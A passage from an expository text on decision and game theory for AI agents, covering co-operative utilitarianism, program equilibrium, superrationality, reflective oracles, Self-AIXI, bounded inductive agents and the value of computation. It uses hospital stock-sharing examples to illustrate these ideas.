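If neither pushes, each has done the best he could, given what the other did, because pushing alone would have reduced welfare from 6 to 0. A group can therefore miss the best outcome even though every member chooses the best act he can. If members instead follow a rule to do their part in the best pattern for everyone, whatever the others do, a member may fail to choose the best act given what the others do. Whiff would push even when Poof does not, and welfare would be 0 when it could have been 6.

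Regan wanted a theory that avoids both defects, and he called such a theory adaptable. The agents who satisfy an adaptable theory, however many there are, together produce the best results they can given how everyone else behaves. He proved that no theory can be adaptable if it only specifies which act each agent should perform.

In the example, if Poof does not push, Whiff's pushing would produce 0, so an adaptable theory must require Whiff not to push. By the same reasoning, it must require Poof not to push if Whiff does not. When neither pushes, both have therefore done what the theory requires, even though they would have had 10 if both had pushed.

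Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, also prescribes how agents reach their decisions. Each agent should take five steps:

1. Be ready to do his part in a joint effort.
2. Identify the other agents who are willing and able to do theirs.
3. Find out how everyone else behaves, or would respond.
4. Work out the best joint plan for the cooperators, given that behaviour.
5. Do his part in that plan.

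If Poof is selfish and will not push, Whiff excludes him at step 2 and does not push either. If both are willing and recognise this in each other, their best plan is to push, and they get 10.

### What the agents must know about each other's reasoning

At step 2, an agent needs to know how the others reason, since goodwill alone is not enough. Poof might want to help but wrongly think Whiff is selfish. Or he might know Whiff means well but believe that Whiff thinks Poof is selfish. In either case Poof may not push, so Whiff cannot count on him to push without knowing what Poof believes, including what he believes about Whiff's beliefs.

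Regan considers adding a step at which each agent checks whether the others have made a mistake so far. But an agent can also make a mistake in this check, or in any further check on it, so the steps never end. A single step that covered its own mistakes would be circular. To decide whether to exclude Poof, Whiff would have to know whether Poof makes a mistake at this step. That depends on whether Poof is right to include or exclude Whiff, which depends on whether Whiff makes a mistake.

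Regan's final procedure works in rounds. Each agent starts by treating everyone else as a possible cooperator, then drops those who would not act on their own conclusions. The agent works out the best plan for the rest, drops anyone who has made a mistake, and repeats this until it finds no more mistakes. It then checks whether the remaining agents are all stopping at this point. If they are, it stops too and acts on the plan. If any of them goes on to another round, it does the same and drops those who stop.

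The last check avoids the circle because it concerns what the others do, not what they ought to do. Regan proves that the procedure takes a finite number of steps and that the agents who carry it out correctly get the best results they can as a group. Once only these agents remain, they must either all stop or all go round again. This is a small coordination problem, but both solutions lead to equally good plans.

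Regan's proof shows that his procedure is logically consistent, but not how an agent could carry it out. When he writes that an agent "ascertains" what another does, he means only that the agent has a correct belief about it, however the agent formed that belief. If Whiff and Poof were programs and each tried to form this belief by simulating the other, neither would finish, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end.

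Sometimes an agent cannot form a correct belief about whether another is willing to cooperate. Suppose Poof becomes unwilling to cooperate if Whiff believes he is willing, and willing if Whiff believes he is not. Whiff is then wrong whatever he believes, much as in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Regan thinks such cases are rare and considers denying that Poof is a real cooperator, but he is not sure how best to respond.

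He also accepts that the procedure takes time and effort, which may outweigh the benefit of a better plan. For practical use, he recommends a single pass through the five steps, with no rounds of checking. An agent also needs to estimate only how many cooperators there are in each group of agents in similar positions, not which agents they are. For forty hospitals in the same position, there are 41 possible numbers of cooperators but about 1.1 trillion possible sets of them.

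### Finding the equilibrium with the most welfare

Whiff and Poof want the same thing, so anyone who can see their table can pick out the best cell. But if each hospital's system cares only about its own patients, a planner who wants the most welfare overall has to find policies that the systems will keep to. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to the policies of the others.

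Suppose two hospitals, North and South, can each share their spare stock, put it in a common reserve, or keep it. The table gives North's gain first and South's second.

| | South shares | South reserves | South keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| North shares | 6, 6 | 0, 3 | 0, 8 |
| North reserves | 3, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| North keeps | 8, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The highest total is 12, when both hospitals share, but then either could get 8 instead of 6 by keeping its stock. There are three equilibria, and the planner would want the one in which both hospitals use the reserve, for a total of 8. In the second, both keep their stock, for a total of 2. In the third, each chooses at random, using the reserve with a probability of 1/3 and keeping its stock otherwise, for a total of about 2.7 on average.

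The equilibrium with the highest total welfare is easy to find in a small game, but a player with a thousand options could randomize over any of about 10³⁰¹ sets of them. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with at least a given total welfare. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this remains true when the game is the same for both players.

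They construct a game from a 3-SAT problem with n switches. Each player can name a setting for one switch, such as "switch 3 is on", and both get 1 if the two settings do not contradict each other. A player can instead bet that the setting the other names does nothing to meet a particular condition. The bet pays 2 if this is right and costs n − 2 if it is wrong. (Similar bets give both players a reason to name every switch equally often.)

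Suppose both players choose at random from n settings, one for each switch, that together meet every condition. Whichever condition a player bets on, at least one of the n settings meets it, so the bet yields at most 1 on average and nobody gains by betting. If the settings leave a condition unmet, a bet on it always pays 2, so the players will not keep to them. The only other equilibrium is for both to use a fallback move, which gives them nothing. The best equilibrium therefore has a total welfare of 2 if the 3-SAT problem has a solution and 0 if it does not.

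Finding a good approximation is also intractable. If a fast program could always find an equilibrium with at least a millionth of the best equilibrium's welfare, we could use it to tell whether the best total was 2 or 0, and so solve 3-SAT. The same is true if welfare is defined as the payoff of the worse-off player, who gets either 1 or 0.

The planner might accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing policy. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (Austrin and Braverman, 2011) gives a simple algorithm that achieves the best welfare if each player is allowed a possible gain of up to 1/2, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. An equilibrium that loose is only weakly stable. The paper also proves that for any smaller allowance, getting close to the best welfare is as hard as the hidden clique problem. In that problem,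 someone takes a random network in which half of all pairs are friends and secretly makes everyone in one group friends with each other, and the solver must find the group. Nobody knows a fast method when the group is small, but the problem is probably not NP-hard, so this is weaker evidence of intractability than Conitzer and Sandholm's result.

A mediator can help players agree by drawing a joint plan at random and telling each player their part. The result is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. Programs can find approximate equilibria of this kind quickly, even in games with many players. But *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast program can guarantee any worthwhile level of welfare in such games. One reason is that the best joint plan can be NP-hard to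 find even if everyone would obey the mediator. According to *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024), guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best welfare is NP-hard even in two-player games if the mediator must draw from a fairly short list of plans.

### Programs that read each other's code

In all these games, the players cannot see how the others make their decisions, but AI systems might be able to. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs before choosing a move. The programs form an equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one.

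In a simpler case, two hospitals each choose whether to send their spare stock to the other. The sender loses 1 unit and the receiver gains 3. Whatever the other does, each hospital is better off by 1 if it keeps its stock. Without access to each other's programs, neither sends, although both would be better off by 2 if both did. If each instead submits a program that sends the stock when the other program's text is identical to its own and keeps it otherwise, both send. A hospital that switched to any other program would receive nothing.

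The same method would let both hospitals in the earlier table share, for a total of 12, compared with 8 in the best ordinary equilibrium. It also makes the planner's task easier, because in a two-player game the planner only needs to find the highest total that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, which a program can quickly compute from the table. But bad outcomes can still be equilibria. If one hospital submits a program that never shares, the other can do no better than submit the same program.

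Comparing texts is also fragile, since one extra space in either program stops them from cooperating. A more robust program would run the other program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, neither finishes, because running the first means running the second, which means running the first again, and so on.

Oesterheld proposed a remedy in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program sends the stock without checking anything. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it, and copies the result. If both hospitals use this program, every simulation has a probability ε of being the last in the chain. Let N be the average number of program runs, including the first. After the first run, there is a probability of 1 − ε that the whole process starts again one level down, so

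N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.01, the chain averages 100 runs, and the chance that it exceeds 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The last program in the chain sends, and every program above it copies that action, so both hospitals always send.

Neither hospital gains by changing its program. If South's program sends with probability q when it plays against North's, it also sends with probability q when North simulates it, because it cannot tell a simulation from the real decision. North therefore sends with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and South's expected gain is 3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q. This is highest at q = 1 as long as ε is below 2/3. With ε = 0.01, South's expected gain is 2 if its program always sends and 0.03 if it never does.

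Simulation does less to help Whiff and Poof, who already want the same thing. Suppose each usually simulates the other and makes the matching choice, but otherwise follows a default. If both defaults are to push, both push. If Whiff's default is to push and Poof's is not to, each pushes about half the time, independently of the other. Expected welfare is then about 4, less than if neither had pushed. The agents need to settle on the same default beforehand, just as Lewis's agents needed a shared premise about truthfulness.

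With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each of those simulates two more. If each program independently stops with probability ε = 0.01, the process has a 99 per cent chance of never ending. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that all simulations at the same depth stop together. If the three programs use no other randomness and store their results, they need at most three different runs at each depth, or 300 in total on average.

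The shared sequence also lets simulation sustain essentially any outcome in which every player does better than the worst result the others could force on it. Without the sequence, simulation can sustain only some of the outcomes that programs could reach by comparing texts. The proofs match the program game with a second game in which a player's move can depend on the depth at which simulation stops. They show that if changing programs would not benefit a player in one game, the corresponding change would not benefit it in the other.

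### Cooperation by proof

A program can search for a proof about the other program instead of simulating it. Suppose each hospital's program looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other program will send its stock. Each program sends its own stock if it finds such a proof and keeps it otherwise. Both programs send, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which also explains why the agent in the five-and-ten problem took the five dollars.

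Let C be the statement "both programs send". If C has a proof, each program finds a proof that the other sends, so both send and C is true. The proof system can therefore prove "if C is provable, then C is true" from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove C, so both programs find the proof and send.

As in the five-and-ten problem, Critch's version of the theorem ensures that the proof of C fits within k symbols if k is large enough. The proof must include k, but writing k takes only as many symbols as it has digits. The proof's length therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of k, so k soon exceeds it.

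Programs can cooperate in this way without having identical texts. It is also safe, because a program with a sound proof system never sends its stock to a program that keeps its own, whereas Oesterheld's program sometimes sends its stock and gets nothing in return.

The main drawback is how long the search takes. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible texts of 1,000 symbols. Checking a proof is fast, however, so the hospitals could supply the proof along with their programs. They would still have to write programs simple enough to prove something about, which may rule out large neural networks.

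### Agents that are merely similar

Agents that cannot read each other's programs may still have grounds to believe that they reason alike. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued that such agents should cooperate, because whatever reasoning leads one to a choice will probably lead the others to the same one. He called this superrationality. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, illustrates it with a letter to twenty people who think in similar ways, care only about their own money and cannot communicate with each other. Each can either give every other participant $2 or take $5. Everyone gets $38 if all give and $5 if all take, but each participant gets $5 more by taking, whatever the others do.

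Whether giving is better on this reasoning depends on how similar the participants are. Suppose a participant's decision to give raises her estimate of the probability that each of the other nineteen will give by d. Her expected gain from them rises by 19 × 2 × d = 38d dollars, and she forgoes $5, so giving is better if d is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

Oesterheld applies the idea to agents too far apart ever to interact. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason about such problems the way we do but have different values. Suppose an agent who cares only about reducing suffering has already removed nearly all of it nearby. She can either gain one more unit of value by her own standard or create a flourishing society worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value other things. If she creates the society, she has evidence that similar agents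 elsewhere will likewise promote her values when they can.

In general, Oesterheld argues that all these agents should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. An example shows why they should use the same weights. Suppose two agents can each produce either 10 units of what they value or 15 units of what the other values. If each gives the other's values half the weight of its own, both choose the 10, because 15 units at half weight count as 7.5. With equal weights, both choose the 15, so each gets 15 units of what it values instead of 10.

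To calculate the sum, an agent needs to know what the others value, how common each set of values is among those who reason as it does, and what it can do to promote these values. The others must also care about what happens in its part of the universe. Oesterheld thinks that studying biological and cultural evolution can provide at least weak evidence about their values.

The agent also needs a common scale for different agents' utilities. Oesterheld proposes weights that give every participant the same gain from the compromise. But each participant's gain depends on what all of them do, which depends on the weights, so an agent has to solve for the weights and everyone's actions together. If two agents estimate the weights differently, they will maximise different sums and lose some of the benefit.

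A causal decision theorist would reject the argument, because a participant's decision does not affect what the others have written in their letters, so giving up $5 does not cause anyone to pay her. An evidential decision theorist can accept the argument but doubt that the correlation is strong enough. Agents may agree about most decisions and still disagree about this one, perhaps because one of them has noticed an objection that the others have missed.

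The correlation can also become irrelevant if a participant already knows how the others usually choose, because she then learns little more about them from her own choice. In that case, d may fall well below 13 points. Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth, where people usually have such evidence about each other. The hospital systems have years of data about each other, so they could probably rely on superrationality only if their programs were very similar.

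Even with perfect correlation and known weights, the agents still have to find the policy that maximises the sum. Finding it is already NP-hard in the special case of identical copies with a single welfare function.

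## Can self-prediction be made consistent, and at what price?

Hospital systems that simulate one another may never finish, because each simulation contains another. Researchers have two main ways to avoid this. One is to assume a hypothetical device that gives every agent consistent predictions, which leads to strong theorems about agents that nobody can build. The other is to let an ordinary program learn, over a long series of decisions, which predictions to trust. Such a program can run on a real computer, but its guarantees are weaker.

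### The grain of truth problem

Suppose that each week a manager hides spare stock in one of two warehouses, and an installation inspects one of them. The installation wins if it picks the warehouse with the stock, and otherwise the manager wins. This game is known as matching pennies. Each side has a list of strategies the other might be using and assigns each a probability. It updates these probabilities as it watches the other side, and plays the best reply to its current beliefs.

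Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who repeat a game in this way end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives some probability to the strategy the other really uses. They called this condition a grain of truth, and the probability can be tiny. Suppose the manager's real strategy involves no chance and the installation gives it a probability of one in a million. Whenever the manager does something the installation thought no more than 50 per cent likely, the probability of the real strategy at least doubles. It cannot exceed 1, so this can happen at most 19 times.

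A suitable list is hard to find because it must already contain the best replies to beliefs about that same list. Suppose each side's list contains only simple rules, such as "always north" and "alternate". The best reply to a mixture of these rules is to work out which of them fits the past, and that reply is not on the list. Adding it to the manager's list changes the manager's beliefs and therefore the manager's best reply, which may be missing from the installation's list.

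*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a small list of strategies that works. Suppose two hospitals decide every week whether to send each other stock. Each strategy on the list is to send stock until a certain week, or forever, but to stop permanently as soon as either hospital keeps its stock. A hospital that expects the other to stop in week 20 does best to stop in week 19, which is also a strategy on the list. But this list suits only one kind of game, and theorems by John Nachbar and others suggested that no large list could work.

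### Randomising where a definite answer would be false

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that makes a large list possible. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 'north' greater than p?", and the program may consult the oracle too. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

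A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output "north", and then do the opposite. A definite "yes" would make the program output "south", so the answer would be false. A definite "no" would fail in the same way. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs "north" with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2. Turing's argument about the halting problem does not apply, because the oracle gives no definite answer for the program to contradict.

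The same thing happens in the warehouse game. The installation inspects the north warehouse if the oracle's answer is that the manager is more likely to use it, and the manager uses the south warehouse if the answer is that the installation is more likely to inspect the north. If the manager were more likely to use the north, the installation would always inspect it, so the manager would always use the south, which is a contradiction. The only consistent solution is for both to choose each warehouse half the time. Neither can then gain by changing its strategy.

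Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can answer all such questions consistently, even about programs that may never stop. If a program outputs "send" 30 per cent of the time and "keep" 50 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs for ever, the oracle assigns "send" a fixed probability between 30 and 50 per cent.

A consistent policy need not be the best one, however. In the earlier example, the manager puts nurses on duty only if a copy of the system outputs "keep" the night before. Keeping the stock does 50 units of good, and sending it does 100 if the nurses are there. If the system keeps the stock with probability p, and the copy makes its random choices independently, sending is worth 100p on average. An agent that compares the two options with a reflective oracle settles at p = 1/2, where both are worth 50. The optimal policy is p = 3/4, which has an expected total of 0.75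 × 50 + 0.25 × 75 = 56.25, but the agent would not stay there because sending would be worth 75 and it would prefer to send every time. Like the two copies that both pick plan B, the agent settles on a causal equilibrium that does worse than the ex ante optimal policy.

Randomising also works only if the manager cannot see the system's random numbers before it uses them. Otherwise, he could make its choice wrong every time.

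### What agents with an oracle can achieve

Wyeth and colleagues define the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with access to one shared reflective oracle. They prove that this set contains every computable strategy and a best reply to any reasonable beliefs about the strategies in it, which solves the grain of truth problem. If the agents know the game and play it repeatedly, they come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

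The result relies on the oracle to avoid the earlier impossibility theorems. Nachbar's theorem assumes, roughly, that for every randomising strategy on the list, the list also has a deterministic one that takes only actions the first might take. The oracle allows randomising strategies for which this is false. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had pointed out another difficulty. A rational agent randomises only if its options are worth exactly the same, and almost any small change to the payoffs would break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their agents consider only games that a program can describe, and that the oracle can influence the agents' beliefs enough to make the tie exact. This answers the objection mathematically, but it is hard to imagine a real predictor adjusting beliefs that precisely.

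The agents can also do well in a game they do not know if they use Thompson sampling. Each agent picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Over time, the probability that each agent's policy is close to a best reply approaches 1. The agents do not need to know at the start that other agents exist.

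No ordinary program can do exactly what a reflective oracle does, but Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer. The halting problem is also limit-computable. A program can guess that another program will run forever, and change that guess if the other program stops. The final guess is always right, but while the other program is still running, nobody knows whether the current guess is final.

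A hospital manager would have the same problem with a system based on these guesses. It might recommend one allocation after a week and another after a year, with no indication of how close either was to the right answer. Limit-computability provides no error bound like the one that made the Swedish travelling salesman tour useful.

All the agents must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption matters for Whiff and Poof, who do worst if only one of them pushes his button. "Both push" and "neither pushes" are each consistent, so one reflective oracle may predict the first and another the second. If Whiff and Poof consulted different oracles, only one of them might push.

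Even a shared oracle might predict that neither agent pushes, because its definition requires consistency but doesn't require high welfare. A designer could look for an oracle that leads to the best equilibrium, but finding that equilibrium is NP-hard even in ordinary two-player games.

### Learning what one will do

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that he introduced in 2000, considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. It plans over all possible sequences of future actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, the agent keeps a weighted collection of policies and gives more weight to those that predict its own actions well. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming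 it will then act as these policies predict.

With five options a week, such an agent compares five actions each week instead of about 2 × 10³⁶ possible sequences of actions over a year. It still has to estimate what would follow each action. As its behaviour improves, its self-model learns to predict the better behaviour, so its estimates improve too.

This process can get stuck. Suppose a drug works only if the patient gets a second dose a week after the first, and the system's self-model predicts that it would never give the second. The first dose then looks like a waste, so the system never gives it. If it did, it would see a week later that the second dose was worthwhile and give it. But it never gets the chance to observe itself doing so, so its self-model never improves.

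Catt and colleagues tried to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but their proof has gaps. It assumes that the agent's own policy is among those the agent considers, without giving a collection of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct such a collection. They leave open a technical condition on the agent's behaviour away from its usual path, which nobody has shown to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

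*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids these assumptions by making the agent take a random action with a small probability ε at each step. It proves that this version of Self-AIXI becomes approximately optimal in the long run. In the example, the system would eventually give a first dose by chance, follow it with a second and learn from the result. But with ε at 1 per cent, forty hospitals that each make one decision a week would make about 21 random allocations a year, and would have to keep making them.

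### An agent inside the world it predicts

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of belief. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. When the agent considers an action, it treats the action as evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about what similar agents will do.

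One of their examples shows how this can lead to cooperation. Two hospitals run identical systems, and each system's objective covers only its own hospital and the current week. A hospital that sends stock loses 1 unit, and the receiver gains 2. At first, each system assigns a 10 per cent probability to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same list as its own. Because a copy sends exactly when the system does, sending is worthwhile only if the probability of a copy is above 1/2. So both systems begin by keeping their stock.

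Every week in which they make the same choice is further evidence that they are copies. If q is the prior probability that a policy from the list would have made the same choices so far, the probability of a copy becomes

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q).

Suppose q falls to 0.11 after four weeks in which both hospitals keep their stock. The probability of a copy is then just over 50 per cent, so both systems start sending in the fifth week. Each further match raises that probability, so they never stop. But if q never falls below 0.2, because many policies on the list never send, the probability of a copy stays below 36 per cent and both hospitals keep their stock forever.

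In ordinary game theory, keeping the stock is the only equilibrium of a single round. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, which takes account of similarities between agents, and show that it can include both hospitals sending stock. They also argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours cooperation between copies, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But the example shows that identical agents can end up never cooperating, depending on the beliefs they start with.

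Treating actions as evidence can also discourage an agent from trying anything new. As in the cosmic-ray example, an agent that takes any departure from its routine as a bad sign sticks to the routine, so it never finds out that this belief is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, however bad, there are beliefs that make it look like the best one.

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study are incomputable, and the hypotheses these agents consider include programs with access to a reflective oracle. The researchers also construct an alternative to the oracle, a universal predictor that can reason about agents using the same predictor, but all the agents still have to share it. They expect that any practical approximation, such as a neural network, will probably lose the grain of truth. Nobody knows how much worse its predictions would then be.

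*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a simpler way of putting AIXI inside its world, without an oracle. Their "joint AIXI" uses one universal predictor for the whole sequence of actions and observations. But AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes how it chooses its actions.

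Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns even an environment that simply repeats each action back to it. Its predictor reserves some probability for the sequence ending. For example, it might give the correct next symbol a probability of 0.6, the wrong one 0.0001 and the end of the sequence 0.3999, even though the sequence never ends. Rescaling the first two probabilities to add up to 1 raises the probability of the correct symbol to 0.9998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this rescaling the predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Whether anything similar holds for random environments is an open question.

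The failure may also never occur in practice. The proof uses a sequence of actions chosen to defeat the predictor, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence.

### Learning which promises to trust

The bounded approach of Oesterheld and colleagues needs no oracle. Their agent makes a long series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, programs that each recommend an option and promise a certain reward in every round.

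In the long run, a boundedly rational inductive agent must not overestimate its rewards on average. It must also have good reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects. For this, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The theory grew partly out of logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It chooses these probabilities so that no efficient trading program could make unlimited profits by betting at them while risking only a limited amount. An agent could try to choose actions by their expected rewards under these probabilities, but it would again have to reason about actions it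 will not take. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this by judging the agent only on rewards it receives.

Their main example is a series of bets on the binary digits of π. In round t, the agent can take either a sure payment xₜ or a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th digit, which is 0 or 1. In round 100, that is about the 1.3 × 10³⁰-th digit, which the agent cannot feasibly compute. If no program as fast as the agent can distinguish the digits from random ones, the agent should value the bet at 1/2.

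The two requirements lead the agent to take the bet nearly always when xₜ is below 1/2 and the sure payment nearly always when xₜ is above 1/2. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly xₜ. Its promises are always true, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. When the agent tests it, the bet pays 1/2 on average, which is more than the promise, so the agent's estimates must also eventually be at least about 1/2. Since the estimates must not exceed the agent's rewards on average, the agent has to earn the larger of xₜ and 1/2, which it can do only by choosing this way. If the payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent earns 0.55 a round on average, compared with 0.45 from always taking the payment and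 0.5 from always betting.

The agent also learns to handle the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which option A gives a reward of 1/2 and option B gives a reward of 1 only if the agent chooses A. A hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 1/2 is always right, so the agent comes to choose A almost every time without having to work out what reward B would have given.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than the money it has. The winner pays its bid, decides what the agent does and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so that even a hypothesis with a bad record gets tested again.

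Suppose the allowance is 1/t in round t, which adds up to about 14.4 over a million rounds. In the adversarial offer, a hypothesis that recommends B must bid more than 1/2 to win and earns nothing when it wins, so it can win at most 28 of the first million auctions.

Meeting the criterion takes only slightly longer than running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis needs on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs on the order of g(t) × q(t), where q must grow without limit but can do so arbitrarily slowly. The agent cannot be as fast as the hypotheses. If it were, one of them could compute the agent's choice and estimate, then recommend a different option with a slightly higher estimate. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis but could never test it, because it would never choose the recommended option.

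The criterion does not make intractable problems tractable. If the hospital system knows how much each patient would benefit, one hypothesis could run the fast knapsack approximation and promise the total it computes. The system would then learn to do at least that well on average. If no efficient program finds a good option, the criterion does not guarantee that the agent will find one.

### What several learners settle on

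Bounded learners can escape some of the bad equilibria in which copies get stuck. For example, the two copies can get stuck both picking plan B, although welfare would be 1 if both picked plan A. If they run the same learning program and always receive the same information, they test each hypothesis at the same time. The hypothesis that picking A yields 1 is then correct whenever they test it, and both learn to pick A. If one copy's input includes the word "north" and the other's "south", they may test A in different rounds, get nothing, and keep picking B.

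Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for bounded learners in general, which shows that two learners playing the same game repeatedly can settle on almost any pattern of joint choices that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed choice. In the long run, each learner always gets at least that guaranteed amount.

In the earlier example, two hospitals can each share their stock, put it in a common reserve or keep it. A hospital can guarantee itself 1 unit by keeping its stock. The learners may settle on both sharing, for a total of 12 units per round, but they may also both keep their stock in 99 per cent of rounds and share it in the rest, for an average total of 2.1 units per round.

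Both agents can learn to share, even though each cares only about the current round and would gain by keeping its stock while the other shared. This can happen if they test the hypothesis "keep" in the same rounds, because each then gets 1 instead of the predicted 8 and has reason to reject the hypothesis. By contrast, agents that learn by minimising regret never settle on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because keeping the stock is better whatever the other does. The criterion makes cooperation possible but does not favour it over worse outcomes.

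### Decisions that come only once

The guarantees in both approaches apply only in the long run, so a bounded learner can meet the criterion no matter how badly it does in its first million rounds. It also learns to maximise only the current round's reward. A hospital could treat a year's plan as one round so that the system would consider the consequences of its choices within that year, but the system would then have only one result a year to learn from.

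Like any agent that keeps experimenting, a bounded learner can do permanent harm by testing its hypotheses. If a hypothesis predicts a high reward for using up the hospital's emergency reserve, the learner may have to try it to find out that the prediction is false. Thompson sampling has the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent can eventually become optimal, in the technical sense, by disabling itself, because every policy is equally good once nothing it does can affect the world.

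A single decision may also have almost no effect on an average. In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, the decisions in a series need not resemble one another, so a hospital system could face a million routine allocations and one decision about how to contain a new epidemic. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the worst choice about the epidemic would lower the system's average reward by no more than one millionth.

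## Can an agent work out how much thinking is worth its cost?

An agent has good reason to think longer about a new epidemic than about a routine allocation, but people go on infecting one another while it thinks. A welfare function that covers everyone affected includes the people waiting for a decision, so the agent has to count the effects of its own deliberation. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. Perfect metareasoning can take longer than solving the original problem, though some rough methods work well.

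### What a computation is worth

According to *Selecting Computations* (2012), James Matheson noted in 1968 that an agent can treat the choice of what to compute as a decision problem in its own right. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later built a theory on this idea. In its simplest form, the value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ V(a | c)] − maxₐ V(a) − cost(c).

V(a) is the agent's current estimate of the expected welfare of action a, and V(a | c) is its estimate after seeing the result of computation c. E is the average over the possible results of c. The value of a computation is therefore the expected value of the best choice after it, minus the value of the best choice now, minus the computation's cost.

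In the earlier example, the hospital system chooses between two allocations. The safer one yields 90 years of healthy life with probability 0.8 and 40 otherwise, an average of 80. The riskier one yields 120 or 30 with equal probability, an average of 75. If the system acts now, it picks the safer one. A detailed simulation could reveal how the riskier one would turn out. The system would switch if the result was 120 and stay with the safer allocation if it was 30, so it would average 100 years, midway between 120 and 80. The simulation therefore improves the decision by 20 years. If it takes three hours and each hour of waiting loses the patients 4 years, its value is 20 − 12 = 8, and the system should run it. If it took six hours, its value would be −4, and the system should act at once.

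Simulating the safer allocation would help less. If the result were 40, the system would switch to the riskier one, so the average would be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87. That gain of 7 is less than the loss from waiting three hours. The value of a computation also depends on which others the agent has already done. Once the system has simulated the riskier allocation, simulating the safer one would add nothing, even if it took no time, because both 90 and 40 lie between 30 and 120 and neither could change the choice.

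The harm from each hour of waiting can also vary. In a growing epidemic, each hour of delay may do more harm than the last. If the first hour loses 1 year of healthy life and each later hour loses twice as many as the one before, a three-hour delay loses 7 years in total and a six-hour delay loses 63.

### Deciding how to decide

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) quotes a 1967 passage in which Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, considers a bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires the gambler to act on everything that follows from what she knows, so she would have to compute the digit even if doing so cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

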